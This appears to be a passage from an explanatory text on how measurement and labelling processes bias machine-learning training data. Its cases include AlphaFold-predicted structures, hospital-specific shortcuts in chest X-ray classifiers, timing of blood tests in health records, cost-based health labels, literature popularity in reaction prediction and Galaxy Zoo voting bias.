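AlphaFold's predictions are also a kind of measurement, and researchers have released a database of more than 200 million. They are tempting as training data because they cover far more proteins than experiments do. Tan, Cao and colleagues (*AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding*, 2025) tested the consequences of training on them, using pairs of experimental and predicted structures of the same proteins. The paired structures differed by only about 0.2 Å on average.

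Tan and colleagues trained inverse-folding networks on either experimental or predicted structures and tested all of them on experimental ones. PiFold, the strongest network in the initial comparison, recovered 43.76% of residues after training on experimental structures and 17.16% after training on predicted ones, a larger drop than any other network's. In general, the networks that did best when trained on experimental structures lost the most, and Tan and colleagues suspect that stronger networks are more prone to overfit the subtle regularities in predicted structures.

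The sequences used as labels are correct in both sets, and the overall shapes are nearly the same, so the damage must come from small differences in the input. Tan and colleagues found that bond lengths and backbone angles vary less in AlphaFold's structures than in experimental ones.

AlphaFold's predictions may also contain small cues to the sequence that experimental structures lack, because AlphaFold computes each structure from a sequence. An inverse-folding network could learn to recover the sequence from these cues, though the experiment did not isolate this effect. Training losses fell similarly on both kinds of data, yet the networks trained on predictions did badly on experimental structures. Learning such cues would produce this result, but so would fitting to unrealistically tidy geometry.

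To fix this, the team trained another network to repair experimental backbones. In some of the residues, they moved one backbone atom to the average position of the other three, and the network learned to put it back. They then ran AlphaFold's structures through this network and trained the inverse-folding networks on the output. On a standard test set, each of five networks regained between 55% and 68% of the sequence recovery it had lost. PiFold's rose from 17.74% to 35.38%, compared with 43.74% when it was trained on experimental structures. The overall distance between the predicted and experimental structures hardly changed, so an ordinary check of structural accuracy would have missed both the problem and most of the improvement.

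### Mistakes that AlphaFold2 did not copy

A network that had only learned to reproduce the database would also reproduce its mistakes. Register errors are a good test of this. In a register error, the backbone runs through roughly the right places, but the crystallographer has assigned the residues to the wrong positions along it, usually shifted by one residue. These errors are easy to make where the density map is blurred and there are no bulky side chains as landmarks. Standard checks often miss them because the backbone looks normal.

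*Using deep-learning predictions reveals a large number of register errors* describes a search for such errors in 16,662 PDB entries with fairly coarse resolution, between 3 and 5 Å. The researchers used AlphaFold2 to predict which residues in each chain should touch. They compared these contacts with those in the recorded structure and looked for stretches where shifting the sequence along the backbone would make the two agree better. They discarded low-confidence predictions and those that differed greatly from the recorded structure.

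About one entry in six (2,954 entries) contained likely errors, 12,674 in total. Many entries contain copies of the same protein, and removing repeats left 4,606 likely errors. The affected stretches made up 2.3% of residues.

Two checks suggest that most of these errors are real. For 403 of them, there was another structure of an identical protein at a resolution of 2.5 Å or better, where the sequence is much easier to place. In 350 of those cases (87%), the method found no error in the higher-resolution structure. The researchers also corrected the suspect stretches automatically, which improved the fit to the experimental maps in about 80% of cases for both crystal and cryo-EM structures.

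A separate program that detects register errors from the maps agreed less often. It can find only errors at least ten residues long, which left 1,556 candidates. It flagged 90 of them. Its sensitivity falls where maps are poor, and most register errors occur there, so the low overlap is weak evidence against the other candidates. AlphaFold2 was definitely wrong in some cases. The human protein calcineurin can fold in two ways, and the method marked the less familiar one as a mistake even though the density clearly supported it.

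The mathematics of label error would predict AlphaFold2's success here. The blur in a map comes from one experiment, and the sequence gives little indication of it. Even if a sequence without landmarks makes a slip more likely, it doesn't determine whether the slip goes up or down the chain. Most register errors are therefore random with respect to the network's input, and correct structures of the same and related proteins outnumber them. Rolnick and colleagues' networks tolerated much heavier random noise.

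AlphaFold2 also had evidence independent of the faulty labels. Its input includes the sequences of related proteins, and residues that touch tend to change together as proteins evolve. These patterns should fit only the correct register.

The test is limited because AlphaFold2 may have trained on the sharper structures used to check the errors, in which case it would have seen both the mistakes and their corrections. The search also covered entries deposited up to April 2022, after AlphaFold2's release, so the network can't have trained on all the errors its predictions revealed. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a network that reproduces whatever its database contains. They don't extend to cooling, which affects nearly every label in the same way and leaves no larger set of correct labels to counteract the effect.

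### Inherited errors and a network's own

An odd feature in a predicted structure may come from the training labels, or the network may have produced it without any such example in its training data. AlphaFold2's "barbed wire" is a clear case of the second kind. Williams, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures*, use this name for wide, looping coils that AlphaFold2 produces in some regions where its confidence is very low.

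The "barbed wire" in AlphaFold2's low-confidence regions has physically impossible geometry. One backbone angle, at the joint between neighbouring residues, is typically about four standard deviations below its normal value. Refinement software pulls that angle toward its normal value in every crystal structure, so AlphaFold2 cannot have learned the distortion from its labels. Williams and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold2 strings these residues together in some default arrangement to fill the gap between parts it can predict, so these regions are not really predictions. In its high-confidence regions, unusual geometry is about as rare as in well-solved experimental structures.

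The excessive regularity that Tan and colleagues found is harder to classify. Refinement makes experimental structures more regular than real proteins, and AlphaFold2's structures are more regular still. A network could add this extra regularity by predicting typical values when it can't tell which way a particular bond or angle departs from them. The average-label result makes this likely, since averages vary less than the individual labels behind them. If so, AlphaFold2 learned only part of its excess regularity from refined structures and added the rest itself.

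Comparing predictions with database entries can't reveal an error that both share. A density map is a better reference because it comes before anyone has settled on a single model. Terwilliger and colleagues (2024) compared AlphaFold's predictions with crystallographic maps, and in their title they called the predictions "valuable hypotheses" that speed up experiments but do not replace them. Experiment-guided AlphaFold uses experimental data to steer the predictions themselves.

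Even a density map is affected by how it was made. It usually comes from a cold crystal, and if the crystallographers took their phases from another structure, the map may be biased toward that structure. A map can show that a predicted side chain is in the wrong place for a cold crystal. To find out whether AlphaFold2 has learned the effects of cooling, researchers would have to compare its predictions with maps from crystals measured at room temperature.

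### AlphaFold in new database entries

Crystallographers now often use an AlphaFold prediction as the starting structure for molecular replacement, and cryo-EM researchers fit predictions into their maps. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, linked 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 to papers that cite AlphaFold2. The share was nearly twice as high for cryo-EM as for X-ray crystallography. Citations are only a proxy for use, since some papers cite AlphaFold2 without using it to solve the structure, and others may use it without citing it.

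Future networks will use these structures as training labels, so features of AlphaFold2's predictions could pass through the database into its successors. The features most likely to survive are those the experimental data can't correct, such as the position of a loop in a blurred part of the map. AlphaFold2's predictions have reportedly also reached a successor directly, as part of AlphaFold3's training data.

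Sun and colleagues looked for a loss of quality using R-free, which measures how well a model agrees with diffraction data kept out of refinement. Structures from papers citing AlphaFold2 had worse R-free values on average, but their crystals also gave less detailed data, and the difference disappeared among structures of equal resolution. Sun and colleagues conclude that researchers use AlphaFold2 on harder targets. They also found that papers citing it were more likely to study proteins unlike any already in the database. The feedback loop may therefore reduce the selection of familiar proteins.

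Equal R-free values are evidence against large errors, but they are less informative about small errors at low resolution, where several slightly different models can fit the data about equally well.

The loop also weakens AlphaFold2 as a check on the database. Crystallographers have a rule against validating a structure with a property that was used to build it. When some refinement programs began to steer backbone angles towards common values, structures started to pass the standard test of those angles even with angle distributions that no real protein would show. The register-error search worked because the researchers who built the old structures had not used AlphaFold2. If a new structure began as an AlphaFold2 prediction, its agreement with AlphaFold2 is much weaker evidence that it is correct.

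## Radiology: scanners, hospitals and written reports

Crystallographers follow much the same steps for every protein, but in a hospital the steps that lead to a label depend on how ill the patient seems. Details of those steps can therefore predict the disease.

### How an X-ray gets its label

The process starts with selection, because doctors order X-rays for patients they are worried about. A technician then takes the image, using a portable machine at the bedside if the patient is too unstable to move. This leaves traces in the image, because each machine gives its images a slightly different look, and the small metal marker that technicians place in the corner to show left or right varies in style between hospitals.

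Next, a radiologist studies the image, often alongside other images and the patient's history, and writes a report. Few research teams can afford to pay experts to relabel hundreds of thousands of images, so most use software to search the reports for diagnoses to use as labels. The radiologist's habits and the software's rules can both introduce systematic errors into the labels.

The steps also affect each other. If doctors use portable machines mainly for the sickest patients, the look of a portable X-ray indicates that a doctor probably thought the patient was very sick.

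### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Radiology studies usually measure a model's performance by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on NIH images, Mount Sinai images or both, then tested them on new patients from the same source and on patients from elsewhere.

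| Training images | AUC on the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

All five outside results were lower, and three of the drops were too large to attribute to chance. The other two drops were in the single-source networks' results in Indiana, where only 39 X-rays showed pneumonia.

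The network trained on both sources gained most of its apparent advantage over the others by identifying the hospital. Mount Sinai's labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of X-rays and NIH's in 1.2%. If the test images had the same rates, about 73% of the pairs used to calculate the combined AUC would match a pneumonia case from Mount Sinai with a pneumonia-free X-ray from NIH. A model can rank all of those pairs correctly just by identifying the hospital. When Zech and colleagues ignored the images and scored every X-ray by its hospital's pneumonia rate, they got an AUC of 0.861. Within each hospital system, the combined network did about as well as the networks trained on that system alone, with AUCs of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

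The combined network's fall to 0.815 in Indiana is therefore mostly a sign that its score of 0.931 was inflated. It scored higher in Indiana than either single-source network, although with so few cases the difference could be chance.

A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The metal markers were a strong clue, but cropping them out would not have hidden the source. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them, on average, were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

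To test whether networks exploit this, the team built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. The third column below is the AUC that the hospital's identity alone would give, calculated from each hospital's pneumonia rate.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Hospital alone | Network, same hospitals | Network, Indiana |
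|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on new patients from the same two hospitals. They did no better in Indiana, and probably did worse. The gap between the last two columns is well established for all four uneven sets, but the decline within the Indiana column is less certain because Indiana had only 39 cases.

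The original difference in pneumonia rates had at least two likely causes. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were portable scans of patients in hospital beds, while all of Indiana's were of outpatients, so Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker. Mount Sinai's labelling software also used a looser standard, recording pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. If a network gives Mount Sinai images higher scores, the increase therefore reflects both sicker patients and looser labelling, and the labels don't show how much each contributes.

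Training and using a model at a single hospital does not necessarily avoid the problem. Another network could tell with 100% accuracy whether a portable scan at Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored one department's images with the colours inverted. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the inpatient wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

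### Hip fractures and the path through the hospital

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained models on 17,587 hip X-rays from one health system, 572 of them with fractures. The models predicted fracture and 19 other variables. Five of these described the patient, such as age and whether there had been a recent fall, and 14 described the hospital's process, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

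The models predicted all 20 variables better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for scanner model, 0.98 for scanner brand, 0.79 for priority and 0.78 for fracture. Without any image, the process variables known when the X-ray was taken predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve the prediction.

The team then tested the fracture model on groups in which these variables were of little help. They matched each patient who had a fracture with the most similar patient who didn't.

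| How the team chose patients without fractures | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Similar on all patient variables | 0.67 |
| Similar on patient and process variables | 0.52 |

The last figure is no better than guessing, so the model had apparently learned almost nothing about fractures beyond what these variables already provided. Matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed the problem.

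The model had little chance to do better, though. To save time, Badgeley and colleagues used a network pretrained on everyday photographs and reduced its output to ten numbers per X-ray, which captured the largest differences between images. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those numbers. A fracture changes only a small part of an image, so the reduction probably discarded much of the evidence of fractures before training began. In terms of the linear model of training, the scanner was very easy to extract and the fracture was very hard.

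Badgeley and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a more carefully built hip-fracture detector from the University of Adelaide, and its AUC was 0.99 both before and after they matched patients. Its developers had used about twice as many images, a higher proportion of fractures and labels that people had partly checked. They had also trained a first network to find the hip joint and crop the image around it, which removed most of the edges and let them keep the joint at high resolution. The matching covered fewer variables than in New York, so some dependence on the unmatched variables could have gone unnoticed, but an unchanged score near 1 makes a large dependence unlikely.

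Even accurate predictions can mislead a doctor if they rest on the patient's circumstances. A doctor who knows that a patient has fallen may treat the model's score as separate evidence, and so count the fall twice if the model has partly inferred it from the image. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient variables as if the two were independent, and got an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together.

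Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, found a related pattern in a large collection of chest X-rays from Boston. Notes from patients' earlier hospital stays could predict the labels on their later X-rays without the images. When the team compared patients whose notes implied the same risk of a disease, some with the disease and some without, image models performed substantially worse. The models may have been inferring a patient's history from the image. But high-risk patients may also be harder to diagnose from an X-ray, and Wang and colleagues could not rule this out. The same explanation could apply to the hip study, although it is less likely there because performance fell to chance.

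### Chest drains

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, but the collapse can be subtle.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14, the NIH collection that Zech and colleagues also used. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain. When the team measured the two groups separately, the AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one, against 0.87 overall. About 80% of the cases in the test set had drains, so the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients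 who had already been diagnosed and treated, although untreated cases are the life-threatening ones.

*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that models gave higher probabilities of pneumothorax to X-rays with drains, even among patients whose labels recorded no pneumothorax. Drained cases might also be easier to detect, for example if doctors drain larger collapses, but this result suggests that isn't the only reason models do better on them.

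Like surgical ink around a skin lesion, a drain can mislead a model even if every label is correct. A model that relies on the drain will fail on untreated patients. But the label itself is wrong if the patient's lung has fully re-expanded and the software has copied "pneumothorax" from a report that mentions the original diagnosis. The model then learns to give the wrong answer even for patients like those in its training set.

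Having a radiologist relabel every image would correct the problem with the labels but not the model's reliance on chest drains. Testing at another hospital might miss both problems, since other hospitals also use drains and may produce labels in the same way. Zech and colleagues warned that a model that had learned to look for chest drains might perform well at other hospitals and still miss collapsed lungs in an emergency department.

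Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, tested MedCLIP, a model pretrained on X-rays and medical text. With a simple classifier added and trained on ChestX-ray14, it had an AUC of 0.840 among patients with drains and 0.812 among those without. This gap is much smaller than the one in 2019, but it is weak evidence that the model ignores drains. Each AUC compares patients only within one group, so a model that raised the score of every patient with a drain by the same amount would show no gap.

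Detecting drains is also a measurement, and it can be wrong. Pedersen and colleagues relied partly on software to mark drains in patients without pneumothorax. When they checked five of those images themselves, they found drains in three that the software had marked as having none. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) used CheXpert, a collection from Stanford that doesn't record drains. It detected them with a network that had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images, and discarded the cases where the network was unsure.

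### COVID-19 images from separate sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. Many had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so a network could get every training label right by recognising the source.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this arrangement by taking 408 positive images from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and negative images from ChestX-ray14. The networks did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly elsewhere, even though their positives and negatives came from the same region.

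The gap could also have arisen because scientific papers tend to print clear examples of a disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected person's lungs can look normal. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, and it also remained when they used simpler networks.

They then swapped the left-right markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they usually appeared in the positive set, multiplied the odds by about 700.

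The networks may also have learned something about the disease. When the team trained a different kind of network to turn COVID-negative images into COVID-positive ones, that network changed the markers and borders, but it also clouded the lungs, as COVID-19 does.

Even the performance that remained on the Spanish data was not all due to the disease. Shoulder position differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a network could use it in both. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance, and that testing on outside data may not be enough to expose a shortcut.

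### Editing diseases into X-rays

Adding a disease to an X-ray without changing anything else is much harder than swapping a marker. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built a free tool of the same name from existing image generators. It takes a real X-ray and a short description, such as "right upper lobe mass", and produces an edited version. Radiologists judged about 93% of the edited images realistic. For the six conditions the team kept, the requested disease was visible in 89% to 99% of the edited images.

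The team took X-rays with no recorded disease, added one disease to each, and found that all four existing models they tested also changed their predictions for other diseases. Adding a lung mass made one model, Ark+, raise its predictions for every other condition by 20 to 58 percentile points.

Some of these changes may be correct. For most conditions, RoentMod enlarged the heart in 35% to 50% of images even when this was not requested, so a higher prediction of an enlarged heart was sometimes right. The test also concerns diseases that tend to occur together, which reflects patients more than the measurement process. But predicting a hernia from fluid in the lungs is the same kind of fault as predicting pneumonia from the scanner used.

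Cooke and colleagues then trained a network on NIH X-rays and edited copies of them. For fluid in the lungs, its AUC was 0.901 on NIH patients and 0.796 on patients in Spain, compared with 0.766 and 0.762 for an existing network trained only on real NIH images. Gains were generally smaller on outside data, and for lung masses the AUC was slightly lower in two of the three outside collections. For pneumonia at Stanford, the AUC increased only from 0.525 to 0.549, still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

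Training on edited images also introduced a new error. Each edit added exactly one disease, so the network learned a pattern of one disease at a time and tended to underestimate a second. RoentMod's edits may also leave marks that radiologists can't see, and a network could learn to detect those marks.

### From written report to label

The labels in most of these studies depend on what a radiologist chose to write. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reviewed a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal" and found that 92% of fractures were labelled abnormal, but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease were. They suggest that radiologists often leave out findings that don't matter for the patient's care. A model trained on such labels learns both what is wrong with the patient and what a radiologist considers worth mentioning.

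Software then has to turn the report's wording into labels. In Mount Sinai's labels, a possible pneumonia counted as pneumonia. Cooke and colleagues, using labels from Boston and Stanford, counted uncertain findings as absent. The same cautious sentence could therefore produce opposite labels in different datasets, and a model trained on a mixture of them could use each hospital's image style to predict which rule applied.

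The report may also contain information that the image lacks. Badgeley and colleagues point out that radiologists often had several images of the same patient, so a fracture might not be visible in every image labelled with it. Other errors are cruder. Pedersen and colleagues found that a chest X-ray collection included a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases.

Labels made directly from the image avoid some of these problems. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that ChestX-ray14 includes positive labels on images taken after treatment, and so repeats its main test on a collection in which a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung. Such outlines are a useful reference for finding errors in the software or the wording, but they can't reveal an error that radiologists share.

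### Asking patients about pain

Radiologists grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which was developed in white British populations in the 1950s. Black patients in the United States report much more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Some of the extra pain might come from knee damage that the grade doesn't measure, although researchers had often attributed it to causes outside the knee, such as stress.

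In 2021, a team from Stanford, Harvard and other American universities tested this by changing the label to the pain patients reported, on a scale from 0 to 100. They trained a network on 25,049 knee X-rays to predict this score. They also trained it to predict the radiologists' grades and other standard findings, to steer it towards medically relevant features, but chose the final version by how well it predicted pain.

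Reported pain is a poor measure of knee damage, because stress, mood and other illnesses also affect how much pain people report. But the network had only the X-ray, so causes of pain that leave no sign in the image acted as random error.

On new patients, the network's score explained 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on average. This gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same grade and 6.1 points among patients with the same network score, so the grade accounted for 9% of the gap and the network's score for 43%.

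If an X-ray reveals a patient's race, the network could learn that Black patients report more pain and predict more pain for them, whatever the state of their knees. Pain caused by stress would then be a systematic error, and the network would appear to explain the gap because it had learned that error. The team found that the score still predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group, so the network had learned more than race. That alone doesn't show that the whole 43% came from the knee.

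In a more convincing experiment, the team retrained the network without any Black patients, which left it almost no opportunity to link being Black with pain. It still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but diverse sets. The team attributes the difference to learning from a wider range of knees, although some of it could come from recognising race.

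The choice of label could affect treatment, because patients with higher grades are more likely to get knee replacements. If surgeons used the network's score instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery would rise from 11% to 22%. The team could not determine which features of the knee the network used, and did not test whether the additional patients would benefit from surgery.

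## Medical records, chemistry, astronomy and weather

Much of what a hospital knows about a patient is on record only because a doctor decided that it was worth checking.

### Blood tests at four in the morning

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, measured how much these decisions reveal. They took the records of 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals within one year, covering 272 kinds of laboratory test, and tried to predict which patients would be alive three years later.

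For 233 of the 272 tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test helped predict survival even after the team adjusted for age, sex and race. Patients who had the test were usually more likely to die. The reverse was true for 22 tests, including cholesterol and others that doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

The team then compared each test's result with its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the patient's last test of the same kind. Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a survival rate of 85.4%, lower than the 91.4% for those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm, even though an abnormal count can indicate infection or leukaemia. Doctors rarely test patients in the middle of the night unless they are worried about them.

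The same pattern held for most tests. The team could study consecutive pairs for 210 tests. In 174 of these, the result or the timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing predicted better than the result in 118 of those 174 (68%).

These models were deliberately simple, and each used only one kind of test. A doctor would read a result alongside many others, so the comparison doesn't show that timing would matter as much in a model that used the whole record. Some of the timing effect may also be biological, because the levels of certain substances in the blood rise and fall over the day.

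*Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily cycle in the glucose readings of critically ill patients that first looked like a body rhythm. Later work traced at least part of it to hospitals taking more readings from sicker patients.

A study can introduce the same bias by requiring patients to have enough data. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, counted the days with laboratory results for 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. On a standard scale of physical health, where higher classes are sicker, patients in the fourth class had about five times as many such days as those in the first. Researchers who keep only patients with plenty of results will therefore include too many sick ones.

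### Health costs as a label for health needs

In the survival study, the measurement process mainly affected the inputs, but it can also determine the label. American health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm. Its developers wanted to find the patients who would need the most care, but they trained it to predict medical costs, which are easy to get from insurance claims. They left race out of the inputs.

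The software treated Black and White patients similarly when judged by cost, the label it was trained to predict. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8.

The gap arises because Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to lower trust in doctors, discrimination by doctors, and barriers to care such as transport and work commitments. A model that predicts costs accurately for both groups must, on average, give Black patients lower scores than equally ill White patients. Removing race from the inputs can't prevent this, because the difference is in the costs used as the label.

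To see how much the label mattered, the team trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
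| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first row to the last, even though any of these labels might have seemed reasonable and each model predicted the other two outcomes fairly well.

The number of recorded chronic conditions also depends on the health system, since a patient who never sees a doctor receives no diagnosis. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* cites a stroke model whose significant predictors included colon cancer screening and sinusitis, apparently because they marked people who used a lot of health care. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the true gap in health is larger than the one Obermeyer and colleagues found. Black patients were also sicker at the same score according to blood pressure readings and laboratory measures of diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, so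 the finding doesn't depend on diagnoses alone.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined health with cost. Black patients had more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score, and Obermeyer and colleagues report that the new label reduced this excess by 84% with no change to the inputs or the training method.

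### Popular chemicals and successful reactions

Chemists also choose what to measure, and they tend to publish the experiments that worked. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* notes that reaction datasets systematically leave out failed attempts, along with details such as how the chemist mixed the ingredients. A model trained on these datasets learns only from reactions that somebody thought worth trying and then worth reporting.

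In 2019 Jia and colleagues tested whether chemists' choices of ingredients reflect what works. They studied a family of metal oxide crystals that chemists grow by heating metal compounds in water with an amine, a kind of nitrogen-containing molecule. Just 17% of the amines appeared in 79% of the reported compounds. The popular amines may work best, or chemists may be copying each other.

The team then ran 548 experiments with randomly generated choices of reagents and conditions. Neither the popularity of an amine nor that of the reaction conditions correlated with success. Models trained on a small set of random experiments outperformed models trained on a larger set that chemists had chosen. Chemists' experiments cluster around a few familiar recipes, so they provide little information about the boundary between success and failure.

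This result covers one family of crystals. In a 2022 paper titled "Machine learning may sometimes simply capture literature popularity trends", Beker and colleagues studied a far more common reaction, Suzuki coupling, which joins two carbon fragments using a palladium catalyst. Drug chemists use it constantly. The team collected more than 10,000 published examples and trained many kinds of model to predict the best solvent and base for each, from simple networks to advanced ones that represent molecules as graphs. None did significantly better than always choosing the solvent and base most common in the literature.

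Suppose two solvents work equally well in every reaction, but chemists use the first in 70% of their papers out of habit. A model that always predicts the first solvent is right 70% of the time. Information about the chemists might improve that score, but more knowledge of chemistry can't.

Databases make the problem worse by leaving out conditions that work. According to *Enhancing chemical synthesis*, the commercial database Reaxys typically keeps only the highest-yield conditions from a publication. For one test reaction, the paper's model ranked the recorded conditions first and an alternative second. A published study had reported a similar yield for the alternative, 87%, but the dataset didn't include it, so a model that ranked it first would have scored lower.

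Models can still predict chemists' choices well. Genheden, Mårdh and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of the Chemical Context for Buchwald–Hartwig Coupling Reactions*, used notebooks from the drug company AstraZeneca to study a related reaction that attaches nitrogen to a ring of carbon atoms. The recorded conditions were among their models' top three suggestions about 90% of the time. But the team found that such models need periodic retraining, because chemists' choice of conditions changes over time. The chemistry stays the same, so part of what the models learned must have been current practice.

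*What can reaction databases teach us about Buchwald–Hartwig cross-couplings?* reports that one phosphorus compound became much more common in the records around 2014 because of a wave of patents on materials for OLED displays, whose makers mostly used that compound. Their reactions also tended to have higher yields than others, so the typical yield in the database rose. A model could easily attribute the higher yields to the compound when they came partly from the kind of molecule being made.

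New experiments can help separate how well reaction conditions work from how popular they are. Later in 2022, a team that included some of Beker's co-authors used a robot to search for conditions that work well across many Suzuki couplings. The conditions it found gave twice the average yield of a widely used recipe, so the popular choice was not the best one. But this doesn't show that the best choice varies between molecules in a way that Beker's models should have detected.

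Even in a large experimental programme, people select which experiments to run. *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?* analyses 66,000 experiments from automated equipment, but chemists mostly submitted reactions that had already failed by hand. The laboratory also chose which reagents to test partly by cost and availability.

### Galaxies that seemed to prefer one direction

On Galaxy Zoo, a website that opened in 2007, volunteers sorted photographs of galaxies by shape and recorded whether the arms of spirals curved like an S or a Z. A galaxy that looks like an S from Earth would look like a Z from the opposite side, so if the universe has no preferred direction, the two should be equally common.

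*Galaxy Zoo* (Land, Slosar and colleagues, 2008) analysed more than 36 million votes on 893,212 galaxies. Among spirals where at least 80% of voters agreed, it counted 18,471 S-shaped galaxies and 17,100 Z-shaped ones. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. With about 39 votes per galaxy, random mistakes by individual volunteers could not explain it either.

The team therefore showed volunteers mirror images of 91,303 galaxies, mixed with unmirrored black-and-white versions. Mirroring turns every S into a Z, so a real excess of S would become an excess of Z, while a bias in the volunteers or the website would still favour S. The team did not reuse the original votes for comparison because volunteers' behaviour changed detectably from month to month.

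On the unmirrored images, S received 6.03% of votes on average and Z received 5.53%. On the mirrored images, S still led, by 5.94% to 5.65%. If the real excess of S and the bias toward S add, their sum is 0.51 points on the unmirrored images, and the bias minus the real excess is 0.30 points on the mirrored ones. The bias is then about 0.40 points and the real excess about 0.11. The uncertainty on each is roughly 0.07 if the errors are independent, so the real excess could easily be zero.

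Land and colleagues corrected their catalogue by lowering the agreement required for Z-shaped galaxies from 80% to 78%, which made the two totals almost equal. They called this method crude, and it assumes that the true numbers are equal, so the corrected totals can't be used to test that assumption. The catalogue can still show whether one direction is more common in some parts of the sky, and the team found no sign that it is.

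Hayes, Davis and Silva (2016), in *On the nature and correction of the spurious S-wise spiral galaxy winding*, found that the extra votes came from volunteers selecting too many S-shaped galaxies, not misreading Z-shaped ones. Volunteers almost never disagreed about a galaxy's direction. Nearly all their disagreements were about whether they could see a spiral at all, and they were slightly more likely to recognise a faint spiral if it curved like an S.

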